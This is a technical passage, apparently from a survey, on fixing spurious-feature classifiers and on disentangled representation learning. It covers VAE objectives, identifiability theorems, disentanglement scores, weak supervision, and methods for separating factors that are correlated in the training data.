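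Corrections were usually weaker with these labels. RR-ClArC dropped from 68.7% to 57.0% on symmetric Smiling, and from 79.8% to 68.8% on Follicles, which is below the uncorrected network's score. But on the symmetric squares it rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, even though the labels were slightly worse than the true ones. Label quality cannot explain that rise, so something else in the procedure must have been unstable.

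### Choosing a model with two validation images

The instability came largely from model selection. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both require choosing a layer, a way of computing the concept direction and several other settings. RR-ClArC also has a strength setting, λ, for which Delzer and Bender tried values from 0.1 to 10 million. They ran many combinations and kept the one with the highest average group accuracy on the validation set, where each small group had two images.

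Suppose a corrected model is right half the time in both small groups of a symmetric dataset. It has a 1 in 16 chance of classifying all four validation images from those groups correctly. Among 50 such models, if their results were independent, the chance that at least one gets all four right is 96%. The search would then select a model with a perfect validation score on the small groups, even though it is no better than the rest.

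On the asymmetric blond-hair data, for example, P-ClArC scored best on the validation images with a projection after the first layer, but best on the test images with one after the sixth. On Follicles, the selected model scored 76.6%, but one that differed only in how it computed the concept direction would have scored 81.1%.

RR-ClArC was even more sensitive, and wrong labels in the validation set increased the problem. On symmetric Smiling with SpRAy labels, one of the twenty models with the best validation scores did about as well on the test as the best model with true labels, so the noisy labels had ruined model selection rather than training. On Follicles with SpRAy labels, picking the model by its validation score was hardly better than picking at random.

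Group DRO and last-layer retraining have few settings to tune, so there were fewer chances to select a model that scored well by luck. Group DRO may therefore be a better choice than the table suggests for a practitioner with only a few minority images, since its gains were smaller but steadier.

CFKD avoids the two-image problem because feedback accuracy counts every edited validation image, about 800 from 200 originals. This makes the estimate less noisy, but it still depends on the quality of the edits and the teacher's verdicts. On asymmetric Camelyon17, Delzer and Bender selected a classifier by feedback accuracy, and it performed worse on its worst group than the classifier did before correction.

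## What disentanglement means and what supervision it needs

Projecting out a concept direction damages the core feature when that direction overlaps with the core feature's, and ordinary training does not prevent this overlap. A representation with a separate part for each factor would avoid this problem. Whether training can produce one depends on how "separate" is defined and on what information the model is given besides the images.

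### Factors, images and latent variables

Suppose n factors of variation, S₁ to Sₙ, vary independently, so that p(S) = p(S₁) × … × p(Sₙ). A fixed function g turns them into an observation, X = g(S). For the pictures of squares, S consists of two brightnesses and two coordinates, and g is the program that draws the picture. Shao and colleagues use this set-up and assume that the factors can be recovered exactly from the image. Noise that affects the image must therefore count as another factor.

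The learner is given only X and trains an encoder that maps X to latent variables Z, ideally one for each factor. Z can't be expected to equal the factors exactly, because nothing in a picture determines whether background brightness is the first or third variable, or whether it runs from 0 to 1 or from 10 to −10. Z therefore counts as disentangled if, after some reordering, each Z_i = f_i(S_i), where f_i is an invertible function of that one factor. The factors are identifiable if every model that satisfies the assumptions and fits the data perfectly produces a disentangled Z.

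Independence is a strong assumption here, since a spurious feature is by definition correlated with the label in the training data.

### Three training objectives

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) introduced the VAE. Training maximises the average over all images x of

E_q(z|x)[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over latent variables, p(x|z) is the probability of the original image under the decoder, and p(z) is the prior. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes every latent variable that carries information about the image.

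If the encoder gives a latent variable mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the prior is a standard Gaussian, the penalty for that variable is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A variable that ignores the image has μ = 0 and σ = 1, so its penalty is zero. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3, so using the variable improves the training objective only if it raises the log-probability of the image by more than that.

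The β-VAE multiplies the second term by a number β greater than 1. With β = 4, the same variable costs 9.2. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, explain the effect by splitting the average charge in two:

average KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

I(x; z) is the mutual information between the image and the latent variables, or how much can be learned about one from the other. q(z) is the distribution of latent variables over the whole dataset. Penalising the distance between q(z) and the prior pushes the latent variables towards independence, as intended. But a larger β also increases the penalty on I(x; z), so reconstructions get worse, and at high β the latent variables may no longer contain enough information to recover the factors.

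Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE keeps the original VAE objective and subtracts a penalty only for dependence:

γ × KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) × … × q(z_d))

This divergence, called the total correlation, is zero when the latent variables are independent. Computing it exactly would take a pass through the whole dataset at every step, so FactorVAE estimates it with a second network. That network learns to distinguish real latent vectors from shuffled ones, in which each entry comes from a different image. The easier they are to distinguish, the larger the penalty. In *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) independently developed an equivalent objective, the β-TCVAE, and estimate the total correlation from batches of data without a second network.

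Low total correlation is not enough for disentanglement. As Kim and Mnih point out, an encoder that ignores its input has a total correlation of zero. Latent variables can also be independent, keep all the information and still mix the factors.

### Why unlabelled images cannot identify the factors

Let S₁ be the brightness of the square and S₂ the brightness of the background, and suppose that they are independent standard Gaussian variables. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

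- A = (S₁ + S₂) / √2
- B = (S₂ − S₁) / √2

A and B each have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is half the variance of S₂ minus half the variance of S₁, which is zero. Since A and B are jointly Gaussian, they are therefore independent. So (A, B) has the same distribution as (S₁, S₂), even though changing either brightness changes both A and B.

A decoder that receives A and B can undo the rotation and draw the picture as before, so it produces the same images with the same probabilities. Unlabelled pictures therefore can't distinguish the two models, however many there are. The FactorVAE penalty can't either, because the total correlation is zero in both. Someone could reasonably want the rotated factors, since A is overall brightness and B is the contrast between background and square.

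Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem is general. For any two or more independent variables with a probability density, infinitely many invertible transformations leave the joint distribution unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one almost everywhere. With uniform variables, for example, one can convert each to a Gaussian, rotate them together, and convert back.

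The theorem rules out a method that works for all possible data, but not methods with a suitable inductive bias. An inductive bias is a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the design of the model or the training procedure. VAEs have such preferences. The usual encoder gives each latent variable its own variance but no covariances. If an image determines the square's brightness more precisely than the background's, the errors in A and B are correlated, and this encoder can't represent them exactly. The objective may then favour the unrotated variables. Whether the favoured variables are the ones a person has in mind depends on the data.

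### Scores for disentanglement

Comparing methods requires a score, and the usual ones need the true values of the factors.

The **mutual information gap** (MIG), from Chen and colleagues, finds the two latent variables that are most informative about each factor and takes the difference:

MIG = average over factors k of [I(z_best; s_k) − I(z_second; s_k)] / H(s_k)

H(s_k) is the factor's entropy, which scales the result to between 0 and 1.

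**DCI** stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. A probe predicts the factors from the latent variables, and R_ij records how important latent variable i is for predicting factor j. Dividing each row of R by its sum gives P_ij. The disentanglement of latent variable i is then

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij

where K is the number of factors. It is 1 if the variable matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all. The overall D is an average weighted by importance. Completeness applies the same calculation to the columns, so it is high when each factor needs only one latent variable, and informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions. The scale is demanding. With two factors, a latent variable that is nine times as important for one as for the other gets 0.53.

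The **FactorVAE score** uses images generated with one factor fixed and the others varying. After rescaling, the latent variable with the lowest variance should be the one that encodes the fixed factor. The score is the accuracy of a majority-vote classifier that predicts the fixed factor from that variable's index. Kim and Mnih designed it to replace an older score that could reach 100% when a model had missed one factor entirely, as in their example of a model that ignored the shapes' orientation.

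All three scores detect the 45-degree rotation. A and B are equally informative about each brightness, so the MIG is zero. When either brightness is fixed, A and B vary equally, so the FactorVAE score is at chance. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, note that mixing the factors linearly in equal proportions gives perfect informativeness but the worst possible disentanglement, D = 0. They also connect the scores to identifiability. With as many latent variables as factors, perfect D, C and I imply that each latent variable is an invertible function of one factor, provided the probe is invertible and smooth and its importance measure is zero only for inputs it does not use.

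Imperfect scores are harder to interpret, and a claim that a model is "disentangled" means little without the name of the score, because different scores can disagree. *FAVAE* (2019) describes a failure of the MIG in which one latent variable holds all the factors. The second-best variable then holds no information about any factor, so the gap is large for every factor. D would be low, because the one variable matters for all of them. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (Jung, Lee and Hong, 2025) reports that FactorVAE reached 0.906 on the FactorVAE score but only 0.161 on DCI, on the same set of car images.

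### What 12,000 models showed

The impossibility theorem left open whether existing methods happened to have the right inductive biases. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues tested this with six methods, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, on seven datasets of simple objects and shapes. On each dataset, they trained every method with the same architecture at six penalty strengths from 50 random starting points (seeds), for a total of 12,600 models.

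The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed. A run with a poor penalty strength often beat one with a good penalty strength because it had a luckier seed.

This would be a nuisance rather than a serious obstacle if the good runs were recognisable. But neither the reconstruction error nor the total correlation nor the VAE objective itself reliably picked them out. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing the method and penalty strength on a dataset with known factors and using them elsewhere. They counted how often the result was at least as good as a randomly chosen model:

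| Score used for the comparison | Same dataset, new seed | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Someone with a new, unlabelled dataset is in the right-hand column, where the advantage over random choice is small.

The penalties apply to random samples from the encoder's distribution, but people normally use its mean as the representation. As the penalty grew, the samples became less correlated but the means generally became more correlated. The one clear exception was a method that directly penalises correlation between the means.

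Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably reduce the number of labelled examples that a later classifier needed. This is weak evidence against disentanglement itself, because few of the models were well disentangled. It does show that running one of these methods on unlabelled data could not be counted on to help.

### A few labels

The theorem no longer applies once training includes the true factors for some images. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) tested how many labelled images are needed by training over 52,000 models on four datasets, with either 100 or 1,000 labelled images. One hundred images made up between 0.01% and 0.5% of a dataset.

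One way to use the labels is to train many models without them and keep the one with the best score on the labelled images. With 100 labels, the MIG and DCI disentanglement were already good guides to a model's score on a large test set. The other way is to add a penalty during training:

−Σ_i [s_i log h(z_i) + (1 − s_i) log(1 − h(z_i))]

Here s_i is the true value of factor i, scaled to between 0 and 1, z_i is the encoder's mean for latent variable i, and h is the logistic function, which maps any number into the same range. The penalty assigns a particular latent variable to each factor, so the latent variables can no longer be rotated freely.

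In 70.5% of trials, using 100 labels in training worked better than using them only for model selection. An encoder trained only on the labelled images did worse than methods that also used the unlabelled ones, so the labels alone did not account for those methods' performance.

The labels could be crude. Training with them still did better in 64.8% of trials when each factor had at most five coarse values, and in 67.5% when a tenth of the values were random. With labels for only two of the factors, the advantage disappeared (50.0%). Locatello and colleagues therefore recommend labelling more factors roughly instead of fewer factors precisely. This advice is hard to follow when correcting Clever Hans behaviour, because a person may be able to name the core feature and the spurious feature but not everything else that varies in an X-ray.

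### Consistency and restrictiveness

If people can supervise only one factor, they need to know what that supervision guarantees. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) splits disentanglement into two properties. S_i(z) denotes the value of factor i in the image that a model generates from z.

- **Consistency:** with Z_i fixed, changing the other latent variables never changes S_i. Formally, E[(S_i(z_i, z_rest) − S_i(z_i, z′_rest))²] = 0.
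- **Restrictiveness:** changing Z_i alone never changes any factor other than S_i. Formally, E[‖S_rest(z_i, z_rest) − S_rest(z′_i, z_rest)‖²] = 0.

Z_i disentangles S_i if both hold. There are matching definitions for an encoder, which swap the roles of factors and latent variables.

A model can have the first property without the second. Suppose the data are pictures of a coloured dot in a round dish, where the colour is an angle on a colour wheel and the dot is equally likely to be anywhere in the dish. A generator uses Z₁ to set the colour and the other two latent variables to set the position, then rotates the dish by the angle Z₁. Fixing Z₁ fixes the colour, whatever values the other variables take, so Z₁ is consistent with colour. But changing Z₁ alone changes the colour and also moves the dot around the dish.

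Colour labels cannot expose this fault. Turning a uniformly filled dish leaves it uniformly filled, so the faulty generator still produces exactly the right pictures with the right colour labels. Shu and colleagues use an abstract version of this construction to prove that supervising one factor by labels does not guarantee restrictiveness. They also found the fault in a real model trained on pictures of simple 3D objects, where one latent variable always determined the object's colour, but changing it also altered the object's shape.

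Labels are often harder to get than comparisons. It is easier to collect photographs of different people wearing the same glasses than to define a label for the style of the glasses. Shu and colleagues proved what several kinds of supervision guarantee if the model reproduces the supervised data perfectly:

| What people supply about factor S_i | Guarantee for Z_i |
|---|---|
| Its value in each image | Consistency |
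| Pairs of images that share S_i while the other factors vary | Consistency |
| Which of two images has the larger S_i | Consistency |
| Pairs of images that differ only in S_i | Restrictiveness |

These guarantees combine. If every latent variable is consistent with its own factor, each is also restricted to that factor. In the dish example, if the dot's position depends only on the position variables, changing the colour variable cannot move the dot. Pairs in which only factors 1 and 2 change, together with pairs in which only factors 2 and 3 change, guarantee restrictiveness for factor 2.

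In practice, the two properties tend to occur together. Shu and colleagues found a strong correlation across 864 models, most of which had supervision aimed at just one property of one factor. The supervision cannot account for this, so they attribute it to the models' inductive biases. They suspect that the correlation led earlier researchers to believe that labels for one factor were enough to disentangle that factor. But nobody had explained the correlation, and there is no guarantee that it will hold on a new dataset.

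The perfect-fit condition also matters, because an encoder whose Z_i never changes gives both examples the same Z_i in every pair that shares S_i. This is why Shao and colleagues add some labels when they use such pairs in a VAE. People can also give looser judgements. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities* (Chen and Batmanghelich, 2019), people judge whether, or how much, two examples resemble each other in the factor of interest.

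### Pairs that differ in a few unknown factors

Two frames from a video of a robot arm usually have most factors in common, but nobody has recorded which ones. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proved that such pairs can be enough to disentangle the factors. In the brightness example, if only the background gets brighter by 1, S₂ changes and S₁ does not, but the rotated brightnesses A and B both change by 0.71. A model that must explain the pair with one changed variable and one unchanged variable therefore cannot use A and B.

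The theorem assumes that the factors are continuous and independent, that g is smooth and invertible with a smooth inverse, that data are unlimited, and that every pair differs in the same known number of factors. For each factor, it must also be possible to randomly draw two pairs in which that factor is the only one unchanged in both. With four or more factors, this condition rules out pairs that differ in just one factor, because any two such pairs have at least two unchanged factors in common.

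The practical method, Ada-GVAE, does not need to know the number of changes:

1. Encode both images.
2. For each latent variable, compute the divergence δ_i between its distributions for the two images.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest δ_i.
4. Treat the variables below the threshold as shared, and replace their two distributions with the average.
5. Decode both images and train with the β-VAE objective.

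If the divergences are 0.1, 0.2, 3.0 and 0.1, the threshold is 1.55, and the method averages every variable except the third. Averaging forces both images to use the same value for each shared variable, so the third variable has to encode anything that differs between them.

On five datasets, including one of photographs of a real robot arm, this method clearly beat the unsupervised ones. Setting β to 1 usually worked best, so the extra pressure towards independence was no longer needed. The reconstruction loss on the pairs also helped to identify good models without labels, and doing this had been the main obstacle for unsupervised methods. Results were better when fewer factors changed. Some of these results are for cases that the theorem does not cover, so the theorem can't fully explain the method's success.

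Specifying which factor changed between paired examples helped when that information was complete. When other factors had also changed, an older method that relied on the information did considerably worse. Anyone collecting pairs "that differ only in the background" should therefore check that the lighting also stayed the same.

Locatello and colleagues ran one experiment that resembles the problem of spurious features. They trained classifiers on the representations using data in which one factor never varied, such as only red objects, and tested them on objects of every other colour. Models with higher disentanglement scores tended to do better, though accuracy was still lower than on ordinary test data. This is an easier problem than a colour that predicts the label, because a classifier cannot use a constant colour to predict the label. The researchers also made the pairs artificially,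 by redrawing randomly chosen factors independently, whereas in a real video a moving arm and its shadow change together.

### Recombination in place of labels

Jung and colleagues replace labels with an assumption about which combinations of factors are possible. Their method encodes two images, swaps a random subset of their latent variables and decodes the result into a composite image. One loss penalises composites that are improbable under a pretrained diffusion model. Another penalises composites that do not yield the swapped latent variables when encoded again.

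A person chooses the rule for combining latent variables from two images into a composite. For attributes such as colour and material, each latent variable in the composite takes its value from the same variable in one of the two images, because a ball has one colour and one material. For separate objects, the composite may include any object from either image, because a scene can contain any of them. Applying one rule to some variables and the other to the rest separates a picture's style from its objects.

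The underlying assumption is factorised support, which means any combination of individually possible values is possible. This is weaker than independence, since a combination may be rare as long as it can occur. It can still rule out some rotations. Suppose both brightnesses are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. A picture with everything bright has A = √2 and B = 0, and one with a dark square on a bright background has A = 0 and B = √2. Combining A from the first with B from the second requires a background brightness of 2, which is outside the possible range, so the composite would look wrong.

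But the assumption can't replace labels completely. If we convert the uniform variables to Gaussians, rotate them and convert them back, the new variables mix the two brightnesses, but every combination of their values is still possible. Each swap then gives a realistic picture that encodes back correctly, so neither loss can detect the mixing. Jung and colleagues report that their method had the best DCI scores for attributes among the methods they compared, and close to the best results for objects. Since their losses use only unlabelled images, those results must depend on the networks' inductive biases as well as the rule for swapping.

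## Separating factors that are correlated in the training data

Most disentanglement methods assume that factors of variation are independent. This assumption is false when the core feature and the spurious feature are correlated in the training data, which is also when separating them would be most useful.

### Why an independent prior favours entangled factors

In the 1,000 pictures of squares, 98% of dark squares have a bright background and 98% of bright squares have a dark one. If a generative model uses two independent latent variables, one for the square's brightness and one for the background's, it produces all four combinations equally often, although two of them each make up only 1% of the data. This lowers the average log-probability of a training image by about 0.6 compared with a model that gets the proportions right.

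An entangled model avoids this loss. Its first variable sets the square's brightness, and its second sets whether the background contrasts with the square. The background contrasts in 98% of pictures, whether the square is dark or bright, so these two variables are independent and the model can match the data exactly. But changing the first variable alone flips the brightness of both the square and the background.

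Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, proved a general version for continuous factors. Their Proposition 1 makes three assumptions:

- The model's prior is fixed and its variables are independent, so p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_n).
- The true factors c are not independent.
- Some smooth, invertible function with a smooth inverse turns the distribution of the true factors into the prior.

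When the factors are correlated, the model can reach the best possible likelihood only if z is entangled. A disentangled model fits worse than an entangled one, so improving the fit can make the separation worse. Even when the factors are independent, the impossibility theorem implies that the disentangled model is only one of many that fit equally well.

VAEs have other inductive biases that might outweigh this, so Träuble and colleagues tested them. They made pairs of factors correlate by sampling training images with probability proportional to

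exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²)

where α puts the two factors on the same scale. A small σ means a strong correlation, because it keeps the factors in a narrow band. For each dataset and value of σ, they trained 180 models, using six VAE methods. The table shows how entangled the correlated pair was in the latent variables, with higher scores for worse separation.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
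|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle (Shapes3D) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Orientation and horizontal position (dSprites) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Two movements of a robot arm (MPI3D) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The effect was large on Shapes3D, a set of rendered 3D scenes, where the typical score for other pairs was 0.09. It was much smaller on the other two datasets. In the strongly correlated Shapes3D models, one latent variable typically followed the joint increase in size and angle, and another encoded departures from that trend. The entangled model of the squares showed the same pattern. Standard disentanglement scores, which average over all factors, were not enough to reveal it.

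*CoInD* (2025) found that diffusion models conditioned on several attributes reproduce the dependencies between those attributes in their training data. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) reports the same for photographs of celebrities.

### Two repairs for an entangled VAE

One entangled Shapes3D model could still reconstruct combinations of size and angle that had practically no chance of appearing in training. Its latent variables contained the information about both factors, but each variable mixed the two. Träuble and colleagues therefore tried correcting trained models with a few labels for the two correlated factors. They used the labels to find the two latent variables that best predicted these factors, fitted a linear regression from the variables to the factors, and replaced the variables with the regression's predictions.

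With 100 labels, the entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. More labels helped little: 10,000 lowered the score at σ = 0.2 only to 0.15. The method failed when the entanglement involved more than two latent variables, or when a factor such as colour had no natural order. Replacing the regression with a nonlinear function could help in those cases.

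The other repair was to train Ada-GVAE on pairs of images that differ in one unknown factor. This often gave a perfect DCI score, whatever the strength of the correlation. The correlation was still present in the pairs. If only the object's size changed, the new size was drawn from those that were usual at that viewing angle, so the change was often tiny. But even a tiny change shows which direction in the latent space belongs to size alone.

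That works because size has many values. If the squares and backgrounds are each either dark or bright, two pictures that differ only in the background always include one of the rare combinations. Someone with only 20 pictures of the rare combinations could therefore make few independent pairs.

### A linear example with full labels

Labelling both factors in every image does not remove the conflict. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol et al., 2021) shows this with a problem small enough to solve exactly. Two factors, s₁ and s₂, each have variance 1, and their correlation in training is 0.8. The model receives x₁ = s₁ + n₁ and x₂ = s₂ + n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are independent noise with variance 0.1. (The paper prints 0.01, but its results match 0.1.) The model has to estimate s₁ from one part of its latent representation, z₁, and s₂ from another, z₂.

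Ordinary regression gives

ŝ₁ = 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂

and the mirror image for ŝ₂. The estimate of s₁ uses x₂ because s₂ is a helpful clue to s₁ when x₁ is noisy. If the correlation at test time is ρ, the mean squared error is

(1 − a)² + b² − 2(1 − a)bρ + 0.1(a² + b²)

with a = 0.81 and b = 0.14. The error grows as ρ falls. The regression explains 91.9% of the variance in training, 87.6% when the factors are uncorrelated, and 83.3% when the correlation is −0.8.

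The regression uses x₂ because the best linear rule for the training distribution does, not because of the path gradient descent takes, so longer training would not change this. Without noise, the regression would use x₁ alone.

Now suppose we require z₁ and z₂ to be independent. For Gaussian variables this means making them uncorrelated, and the best estimate that does so is

ŝ₁ = 1.07x₁ − 0.46x₂

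The method subtracts part of x₂ to cancel what the two inputs have in common, but this also removes some information about s₁. As a result, it performs worse than ordinary regression even on uncorrelated data.

Funke and colleagues prove that some such loss is unavoidable. If s₁ and s₂ share information and z₁ and z₂ share none, then at least one part fails to determine its own factor:

I(z_k; s_k) < H(s_k) for some k

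If each part determined its factor exactly, the parts would have to be as dependent as the factors are.

The alternative is to require independence only after fixing a factor:

I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0

Using x₁ alone for the first part and x₂ alone for the second satisfies both conditions, because once s₁ is fixed, only the noise n₁ varies in x₁, and n₁ is independent of x₂. The best estimates are x₁/1.1 and x₂/1.1. (The paper prints the identity matrix, but its figure of 90.9% requires this scaling.) The error is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091, whatever the correlation.

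| Requirement on the two parts | Correlation 0.8 (training) | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 87.6% | 83.3% |
| Independent | 69.8% | 65.0% | 60.1% |
| Independent given each factor | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Conditional independence therefore costs one point on data like the training data and keeps its accuracy when the correlation changes.

### Why conditional independence is the right requirement

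Two factors can correlate because of a common cause, such as the way people collected the images. Each latent part should depend on its own factor, so the parts will correlate too, but only through the factors. Holding either factor fixed should therefore remove the correlation between the parts. If the parts still depend on each other, one has picked up information about the other's factor.

In the pictures of squares, a part of the representation that encodes the square perfectly also predicts the background in 98% of cases, which is no reason to penalise it. But among the 500 dark squares, its distribution should be the same whether the background is bright or dark. If the distribution differs, that part also encodes information about the background.

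Funke and colleagues enforce this condition with a second network, the discriminator, which competes with the encoder:

1. Encode a batch of images and split each latent representation into one part per attribute.
2. Train a linear classifier on each part to predict its attribute.
3. Choose one attribute and one of its values, such as "smiling", and keep only the images with that value.
4. Make artificial representations by joining the smiling part of one of these images to the remaining parts of another.
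5. Train the discriminator to tell real representations from artificial ones, and train the encoder to make them indistinguishable.
6. Do the same for every value of every attribute.

FactorVAE also shuffles latent variables between images, but without the third step. Shuffling breaks the correlation between the factors, so an encoder trained to make the shuffled and original vectors indistinguishable has to discard information about the factors. Researchers have also used dependence penalties on medical images, where the label and the spurious feature can conflict in the same way.

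#### Smiling men and women

Funke and colleagues tested the method on photographs of celebrities, selected so that most men in the training set smiled and most women did not (a correlation of 0.8 between being male and smiling). The table gives the percentage of misclassified faces in each group.

| Training | Women, not smiling (common) | Men, smiling (common) | Women, smiling (rare) | Men, not smiling (rare) |
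|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 4% | 5% | 33% | 49% |
| With independence | 24% | 28% | 11% | 26% |
| With conditional independence | 9% | 9% | 19% | 25% |

Requiring conditional independence raised worst-group accuracy from 51% to 75% and average group accuracy from 77% to about 85%, but roughly doubled the error rate in the two common groups. If both attributes are evenly split, the rare groups make up a tenth of the data, and the overall error rate on data like the training set would rise from about 8% to 10%. Requiring full independence did almost as well on the worst group but would raise that rate to about 25%.

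The DCI disentanglement score, measured on uncorrelated images, rose from 0.46 to 0.81. The FactorVAE score was nearly perfect for all three versions, so it did not show the difference. The encoder was a small fully connected network with 50 units per layer, and a modern image network might start from a better baseline.

#### What the method needs

The researcher has to know both factors and have labels for them. The labels can be incomplete, because the shuffling in step 4 requires only the label of the chosen attribute. With labels for 5% of the images per attribute, the method still beat the other two when the correlation changed.

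The attributes must also be discrete, because nobody could collect a group of images with exactly the same value of a continuous attribute. The computation required grows with the number of attributes and values. Someone must already know which correlation to discard, because the method treats correlations the same way whether or not they will hold in future.

Conditional independence also cannot make up for combinations missing from the training data. If every dark square had a bright background, holding the square's brightness constant would hold the background constant too, so a part of the representation that encoded only the background would satisfy the condition. Even with a few exceptions, the discriminator has little to learn from, since with a 98-to-2 split, a batch of 100 pictures contains on average one from each rare group.

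### Correlations hidden inside a label

Holding a label constant is not enough when it covers several kinds of example. Suppose the task is to classify digits as odd or even, and most 8s are red while most 2s are green. Among the even digits, shape still predicts colour. The penalty then discourages the shape part from distinguishing an 8 from a 2, even though a network can classify them as even by recognising individual digits.

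*Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (Hu and Chen, 2026) compares methods on coloured digits, with the correlations reversed at test time. Ordinary training reached 79.2% accuracy, Funke and colleagues' method 58.5%, and Hu and Chen's method, CoDID, 85.2%. CoDID looks for clusters within each label value, enforces independence within each cluster, and then repeats the clustering on the improved representation.

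Simply alternating the two steps can compound clustering errors. If a cluster mixes 8s with 2s, the penalty makes the two digits harder to tell apart, which makes the next clustering worse. A version that alternated the steps using k-means, a standard clustering method, scored 76.5%. CoDID therefore learns weights for the shuffled representations so that the shape part still predicts the label after each update. It also uses differences between these weights to help decide which clusters to split.

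The 58.5% comes from data that Hu and Chen built to contain strong hidden correlations. In a test on new people using motion-sensor recordings, where hidden correlations occur naturally, Funke and colleagues' method did about as well as ordinary training (71.4% against 71.2%), while CoDID reached 86.2%. So hidden correlations are a serious risk for the older method, but it won't necessarily fail wherever they occur. CoDID still needs labels for both attributes, though not for the clusters.

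*CAD-VAE* (2025) uses a separate latent code for the information shared by the target and a sensitive attribute, then minimises the remaining dependence given that code.

### The price of a strict separation

With labels, it is also possible to calculate how much each kind of separation costs. Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, look for linear transformations of an existing representation that pair each latent variable with one labelled factor. They measure alignment by the correlation within each pair and prove that it never decreases in this order:

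1. Each latent variable may correlate only with its own factor.
2. The latent variables must be uncorrelated with each other.
3. An adjustable setting, λ, moves gradually from the second case to the fourth.
4. The latent variables may correlate freely.

In the linear example above, the correlation between each latent variable and its factor is 0.50 in the first case, 0.84 in the second and 0.96 in the last. The conditionally independent solution lies between the last two, at λ ≈ 0.8, with a correlation of 0.95. On correlated training data, the first case's requirement lowers this correlation the most of the four, although it seems natural because the square's variable should ideally have nothing to do with the background.

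Each case has a formula for the best transformation, so researchers can apply the transformation to a pretrained model such as CLIP without retraining the model. The formulas control only linear correlation, and they do not determine which value of λ will work best on new data.

### Separating correlated factors without labels

Methods without labels need some other assumption in place of independence. One is factorised support, the assumption behind the recombination method of Jung and colleagues that any combination of values can occur. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, turned it into a penalty for an autoencoder:

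Σ_{i<j} max_{z ∈ Z_i × Z_j} min_{z′ ∈ Z_ij} d(z, z′)

Z_i contains the values that latent variable i takes in a batch, Z_ij contains the pairs of values that occur together, and d is distance. The penalty is the largest distance from any possible pair, combining a value from Z_i with one from Z_j, to the nearest pair in Z_ij. If a batch contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), the possible pair (0, 1) is at distance 1 from the nearest real pair. Adding one example each of (0, 1) and (1, 0) brings the penalty to zero, no matter how common the other pairs are.

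Each batch still has to contain the rare combinations. With the squares split 98 to 2, a random batch of 64 would contain both rare combinations only about a fifth of the time.

Roth et al. and Jung et al. both tested their methods on Shapes3D with one, two or three correlated pairs of factors at σ = 0.1. Such tests are still unusual. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) points out that standard benchmarks sample each factor independently, although many identifiability theorems allow dependence. The table gives DCI scores.

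| Correlated pairs in training | β-VAE | Roth's penalty alone | β-VAE with Roth's penalty | Jung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Roth's penalty helped, but scores still fell sharply with three pairs. The newer method's scores hardly declined. The σ = 0.1 setting is a strong correlation, although Jung and colleagues call it a "0.1 correlation", which makes the test sound easier than it is. The columns come from different papers with different networks, and the last column averages only three runs per correlated setting, so the newer method's stability is more informative than its lead.

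Factorised support does not easily explain that stability. At σ = 0.1, the smallest value of one factor is about e⁻⁵⁰ times as likely to occur with the largest value of the other as with the matching value. Such combinations are absent from any real dataset. Jung and colleagues use a diffusion model trained on the same data to judge whether their composite images are realistic, and there is no obvious basis for it to rate these combinations as realistic. The networks' own biases must explain part of the stability.

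Factorised support also does not guarantee robust classification. In Hu and Chen's test on coloured digits, Roth's method scored 66.5%, well below the score for ordinary training.

#### Factors that change the image in different ways

Another approach defines factors by their effects on the image instead of their distribution. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, require these effects to be orthogonal. If f turns factors into an image, then

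(∂f/∂z_i) · (∂f/∂z_j) = 0 for i ≠ j

Brightening the square and brightening the background affect separate sets of pixels, so the two changes have a dot product of zero. Changes to overall brightness and contrast, the rotated factors from the impossibility argument, both affect every pixel. Their dot product is zero only if the square and the background cover equal areas.
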